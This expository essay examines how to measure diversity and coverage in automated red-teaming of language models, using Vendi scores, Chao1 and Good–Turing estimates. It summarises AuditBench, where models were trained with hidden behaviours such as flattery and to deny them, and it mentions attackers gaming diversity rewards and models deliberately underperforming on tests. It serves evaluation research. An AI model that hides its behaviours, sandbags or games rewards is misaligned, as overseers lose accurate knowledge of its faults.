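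In a hypothetical example, two large sets of successful attacks are each divided into equal-sized groups, with a cosine distance of zero between attacks in the same group. Set A has two groups at a distance of 0.8 from each other. Set B has ten groups, each at a distance of 0.4 from all the others.

Two attacks picked at random from A come from different groups half the time, so the mean distance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. In B they come from different groups nine times in ten, so the mean distance is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If each group is a separate failure, B contains five times as many failures as A but scores lower.

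For $k$ equal groups at distance $d$, the mean distance is

$$d\left(1-\frac1k\right)$$

Going from two groups to ten raises the mean distance from $0.5d$ to $0.9d$, but going from ten to a thousand adds less than $0.1d$. Doubling $d$, the distance between groups, always doubles the mean distance. Beyond the first few groups, the mean distance therefore depends almost entirely on how far apart the groups are.

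The Vendi score does better here. It uses similarities, which are 1 minus the distances, so the similarity between groups is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B. For $k$ equal groups with similarity $s$, the scaled similarity table has one eigenvalue of $(1+(k-1)s)/k$ and $k-1$ eigenvalues of $(1-s)/k$, and the rest are zero. The score is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. A has eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.4, which give a score of about 2.0. B has one eigenvalue of 0.64 and nine of 0.04, which give about 4.2.

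| Set | Groups | Distance between groups | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| B | 10 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 4.2 |
| C | 5 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 4.7 |

The Vendi score ranks A and B correctly, but it gives B's ten groups a value of about four because the groups resemble each other. It also ranks set C, which has five groups, above B.

A Vendi score gives the number of different texts a sample is equivalent to, not the number of failures found, and it depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Zhao and colleagues calculated their scores on samples of 1,000 attacks. Their scores are below 1, which would make sense if they divided by 1,000. In that case, DiveR-CT's attacks at the highest threshold were equivalent to 728 different texts by wording but only 110 by meaning.

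Different scores for wording can also rank the same methods differently. At a success rate of about 69 percent, DiveR-CT had a higher Vendi score for wording than the curiosity method (0.964 against 0.559) but a lower share of distinct three-word sequences (0.648 against 0.673), although the paper describes DiveR-CT as consistently ahead on this kind of measure. The conflict is larger for the untrained attacker. Its few successes were less varied than those of the plain reinforcement-learning attacker by mean distance (0.018 against 0.031), but far more varied by Self-BLEU, scaled so that higher means more varied (0.533 against 0.037).

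### Padding and attacks that look alike

An attacker trained on a diversity score can raise it without finding anything new. The attackers trained by Beutel and colleagues did this by padding their attacks. To see why padding works, suppose a simplified encoder represents a text as the sum of two vectors of equal length, one for the request and one for the padding, and that unrelated texts have vectors at right angles. Two copies of the same request with unrelated padding then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and a distance of 0.5, which is more than the distance between two different failures in set B.

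The length term that Beutel and colleagues added reduces the reward for padding, but padding can still pay off. If padding raises the novelty term from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers the length term from 1 to its minimum of 0.5, their product still rises from 0.20 to 0.25. Greater length can also lower a diversity score, since longer attacks in Tava's runs tended to be closer together.

Diversity scores can also rise when a reader would see little change. In Beutel and colleagues' comparison, the curiosity method had four times the mean distance of plain reinforcement learning, but they found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". This was their impression of a competing method, and a blind comparison would be stronger evidence. However, the examples Hong and colleagues printed for the same method also kept returning to one subject.

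Removing near-duplicates before counting helps only a little. Tava counted attacks as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity was above 0.95. The share of near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5 percent to between 13 and 21 percent by the end of training, so most attacks still passed as different. Tava points out that paraphrases of a single template can fall below the cutoff, and that the number of templates is unknown.

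### Scores that match the reward

Attackers tend to do best on the score they trained on. Beutel and colleagues rewarded one attacker for variety in style and another for variety overall. On the safety task, the first scored higher on style diversity and the second scored slightly higher on overall diversity. The researchers took this as evidence that the method worked as intended, but added that the field needs better ways to measure diversity.

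Similarly, among the DiveR-CT variants at that success rate, the one whose novelty bonus used the whole history had the highest mean distance but the lowest variety by Self-BLEU.

A diversity score reflects both real variety and the quirks of whatever computes it. An attacker trained on the score benefits from both. For example, it may learn an odd phrasing that the encoder happens to place far from everything else. If the same score is then used to compare attackers, one trained on a different score gets credit only for variety that both scores recognise.

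DiveR-CT rewards novel meaning using the same sentence encoder as the evaluation, and it rewards novel wording by comparing word sequences of the same lengths as the Self-BLEU score does. The curiosity method also trained on these features, so comparing the two is reasonably fair. Both have an advantage on these scores over plain reinforcement learning, which had no novelty reward. A better test would use a measure that none of the attackers trained on, such as having people sort the target's replies by kind of failure.

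### Variety among successes

Zhao and colleagues calculate diversity only over attacks that the judge counted as successful. This keeps an attacker from earning a high score with varied attacks that all fail. But it also makes the score vulnerable to the judge's errors, since a varied set of failed attacks can still score well if the judge wrongly counts them as successful.

Even with a perfect judge, an attacker can lower its diversity score by succeeding more often. If one attacker finds ten different failures once each, all at distance 0.4 from each other, the mean distance over pairs of attacks is 0.4. Another attacker finds the same ten and then repeats one of them 90 times. Of its 4,950 pairs of attacks, 4,095 consist of two copies of the same failure, so its mean distance is only 0.07. Testers would learn about the same ten failures from either attacker. A low mean distance can therefore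 mean that an attacker found few failures, or that it found many and then repeated itself.

Averaging over runs also hides whether different runs found different failures. If three attackers trained from different random seeds each collapse onto a single failure, each has a mean distance of zero, and so does the average. The average is zero whether all three settled on insults or one settled on insults, one on leaked phone numbers and one on dangerous advice. Pooling the attacks before counting failure classes separates the two cases, because the pool contains one class in the first and three in the second.

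An average distance can also miss differences in tactics. Tava's runs 1 and 3 had about the same average distance, but run 1's tactics were less varied. Their entropy over the last four updates was equivalent to about two equally common tactics, while run 3's never fell below about three and a half.

Two methods can also have the same success rate when their attacks differ greatly in variety. Beutel and colleagues took the most effective of ten attempts at each goal, and by that measure plain reinforcement learning and their own multi-attempt method both succeeded 100 percent of the time, although one of them wrote nearly the same attack every time.

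A count of failure classes is easier to interpret than any of these. *Beyond Static Rules* (2026), which tests systems that translate questions into database queries, merges confirmed discoveries that have the same root cause, then divides the number of attempts by the number of distinct discoveries. An attacker that finds 12 distinct failures in 6,000 attempts averages 500 attempts per discovery, and further attempts that only repeat those failures raise that average. Red-teaming testers could report this figure along with the number of classes each run found and the number found by at least one run.

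Counting distinct failures still requires deciding when two failures are the same. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests the practical rule of treating a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. By that rule, 200 differently worded requests that one fix would stop count as a single failure. But someone has to develop the fixes, or at least predict what they would cover. The paper also allows testers to use a fixed list of categories or an embedding distance, though with an embedding distance the count again depends on the encoder's quirks.

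### Estimating what remains unfound

Red-teaming can miss failures, so the number found may be lower than the total. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey an area, and they estimate how many species they missed from the number they saw only once or twice.

Say that testers have 200 successful attacks covering 12 failure classes, of which five appeared once and two appeared twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success belongs to a new class is the number of classes seen once divided by the number of successes, or 5/200 = 2.5 percent. The Chao1 estimator gives the total number of classes. With $f_1$ classes seen once and $f_2$ seen twice, it is

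$$S_{\text{seen}}+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=12+\frac{25}{4}\approx 18$$

So about six classes may be missing, even though only one success in 40 would reveal one.

The reasoning behind Chao1 is short. Suppose a sample of this size contains class $i$ an average of $\mu_i$ times, and that the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The expected numbers of classes seen zero, one and two times are

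$$f_0=\sum_i e^{-\mu_i},\qquad f_1=\sum_i \mu_i e^{-\mu_i},\qquad f_2=\tfrac12\sum_i \mu_i^2 e^{-\mu_i}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $f_1^2\le 2f_0f_2$, so at least $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ classes are missing on average. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to collections of music, notes that the coverage estimate is therefore an upper limit. In the example, the testers have found at most about two thirds of the classes, subject to sampling error.

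According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), a standard estimator of how many new species will appear works well for up to as many new samples as the original survey contained, but can become unstable beyond that. The 200 successes could therefore support a forecast of how many new kinds of failure will appear in the next 200, but not in the next 2,000.

### What a trained attacker does to the estimates

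These estimators assume that every sample is an independent draw from the same distribution. A trained attacker violates this assumption because it changes in response to its earlier results. The table shows four attackers that have all found the same 12 classes.

| Behaviour | Successes | Classes seen once, twice | Good–Turing | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws attacks independently | 200 | 5, 2 | 2.5% | 18 |
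| Does the same, then repeats a common failure 9,800 times | 10,000 | 5, 2 | 0.05% | 18 |
| Repeats each failure at least three times | 200 | 0, 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Avoids failures it has already found | 14 | 10, 2 | 71% | 37 |

In the second row, the estimated chance of a new failure falls by a factor of 50 only because the attacker repeated itself. An attacker that learns from and exploits each success may end up in the third row, where the estimates suggest that nothing is left to find. A strong novelty bonus has the opposite effect, because it keeps most classes from appearing more than once even if the attacker has already found nearly all of them.

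Testers can restore the assumption by stopping training and sampling independently from the finished attacker. The estimate then covers only the failures that this attacker would eventually find. If the attacker never writes a request that could lead to a leaked phone number, the estimate will omit that leak however many samples testers draw.

### Estimates in software and AI testing

Software engineers have used these methods for fuzzing, which tests a program by automatically feeding it many generated inputs to make it fail. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as the discovery of species and uses the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much risk remains when a fuzzer has stopped finding new faults.

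Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, object that a fuzzer's estimate describes the inputs the fuzzer generates, not how people use the program. They apply the same formula to reports from users testing a program before release, to estimate the share of users who would encounter an unknown fault. The objection also applies to a red-teaming attacker, because its attacks may be nothing like what users write.

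The estimate they call an upper bound is one only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common faults and 50 user encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1 percent and the true value averaged 7.7 percent. But the estimate fell below the true value in 43 percent of single samples, and a developer who relied on one of those samples would have underestimated the risk.

Li and colleagues provide a stronger guarantee for AI systems. Their method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session reveals a new kind of failure, and developers can check it after every session without invalidating it. It works like a bet. To rule out a chance of $u$ or more, a score starts at 1, and each session multiplies it by

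$$1+\lambda(u-z)$$

where $z$ is 1 if the session revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the true chance is at least $u$, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. With $u=0.01$ and $\lambda=1$, about 300 sessions in a row without a new failure would bring it to 20. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because nobody knows in advance when the chance will fall below $u$.

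In tests on records of people using coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checking. An extension replaces some of the human labels with labels from a cheap judge.

The basic guarantee requires tasks drawn independently from real use. Li and colleagues extend it to tasks chosen adaptively from a different distribution, as long as the testers know how the two distributions differ. This condition would be hard to meet with a trained attacker, because testers can calculate how likely the attacker was to write a given prompt but rarely know how likely a user is to write it.

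Counting the different meanings in a language model's answers to one question fits the estimators' assumptions better, because the model stays the same while it answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses unseen-species methods for this because a small sample of answers tends to miss some meanings. None of these studies applies the estimators to an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

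### Models with planted faults

Testers can measure coverage directly if they plant the faults themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained it not to admit the behaviour when asked.

Sheshadri and colleagues had an investigator agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. They gave the agent different sets of tools and ran it 16 times per model with each set. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. With the best tool, which used a helper model to write a varied batch of prompts, it did so in 58.0 percent.

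One of the other tools gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an open-source program that turns written instructions into test conversations. The summaries lowered the overall rate to 30.9 percent, but the agent found different behaviours with them.

| Hidden behaviour | Chat alone | With an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information when animals might come to harm | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 with Petri |
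| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri |
| Opposes AI regulation (one version of the model) | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 with a tool that reads the model's internal features |

Testers who compared only the overall rates would have discarded Petri, although it more than doubled the number of runs that found the second behaviour. Two of the batch-prompting tools found the opposition to regulation in 15 of 16 runs. When the agent used chat alone, it usually missed another behaviour, giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and no tool that examined the model's internals helped. A tool that sampled the kinds of user message the model predicted revealed this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

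Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's misses to its standard instructions, most of which concern high-stakes sabotage. The agent also relied too much on the summaries, and questioned the model roughly a third as often when it read them. The selection of conversations may also have contributed, because the researchers kept only the 50 of about 318 conversations per model that a judge scored as most concerning and bizarre. A mild behaviour could drop out there, much as a leak with a low toxicity score drops out of an attacker's training, but the study did not test other selection methods.

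The agent sometimes found evidence of a fault but misidentified it. One model became steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery even though the Petri summaries described it directly. The agent's success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, where it did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with chat alone.

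AuditBench provides no direct evidence about reward design because it varied the tools and did not use reinforcement learning to train the investigator agent for the task. The earlier studies that Sheshadri and colleagues summarise don't compare rewards either. In one, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that the researchers had trained into a model. In another, testers who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Other researchers have planted trojans, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger, and detected one from the model's internal activity.

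An experiment on rewards could use the same kind of model, with ten planted faults, five that produce toxic text and five that don't. Researchers could train several attackers per reward, giving each the same number of attempts. If the attackers with a toxicity reward found only the five toxic faults, while those with a pass/fail reward found some of each kind, researchers could see the difference from the list of faults found, without using an embedding. The judge would have to recognise all ten faults, or the experiment would measure which faults the judge misses instead.

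Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training of this kind can leave clear traces inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues also left in place any odd behaviours the original model had, so an attacker that found one would have received no credit for discovering a real fault.
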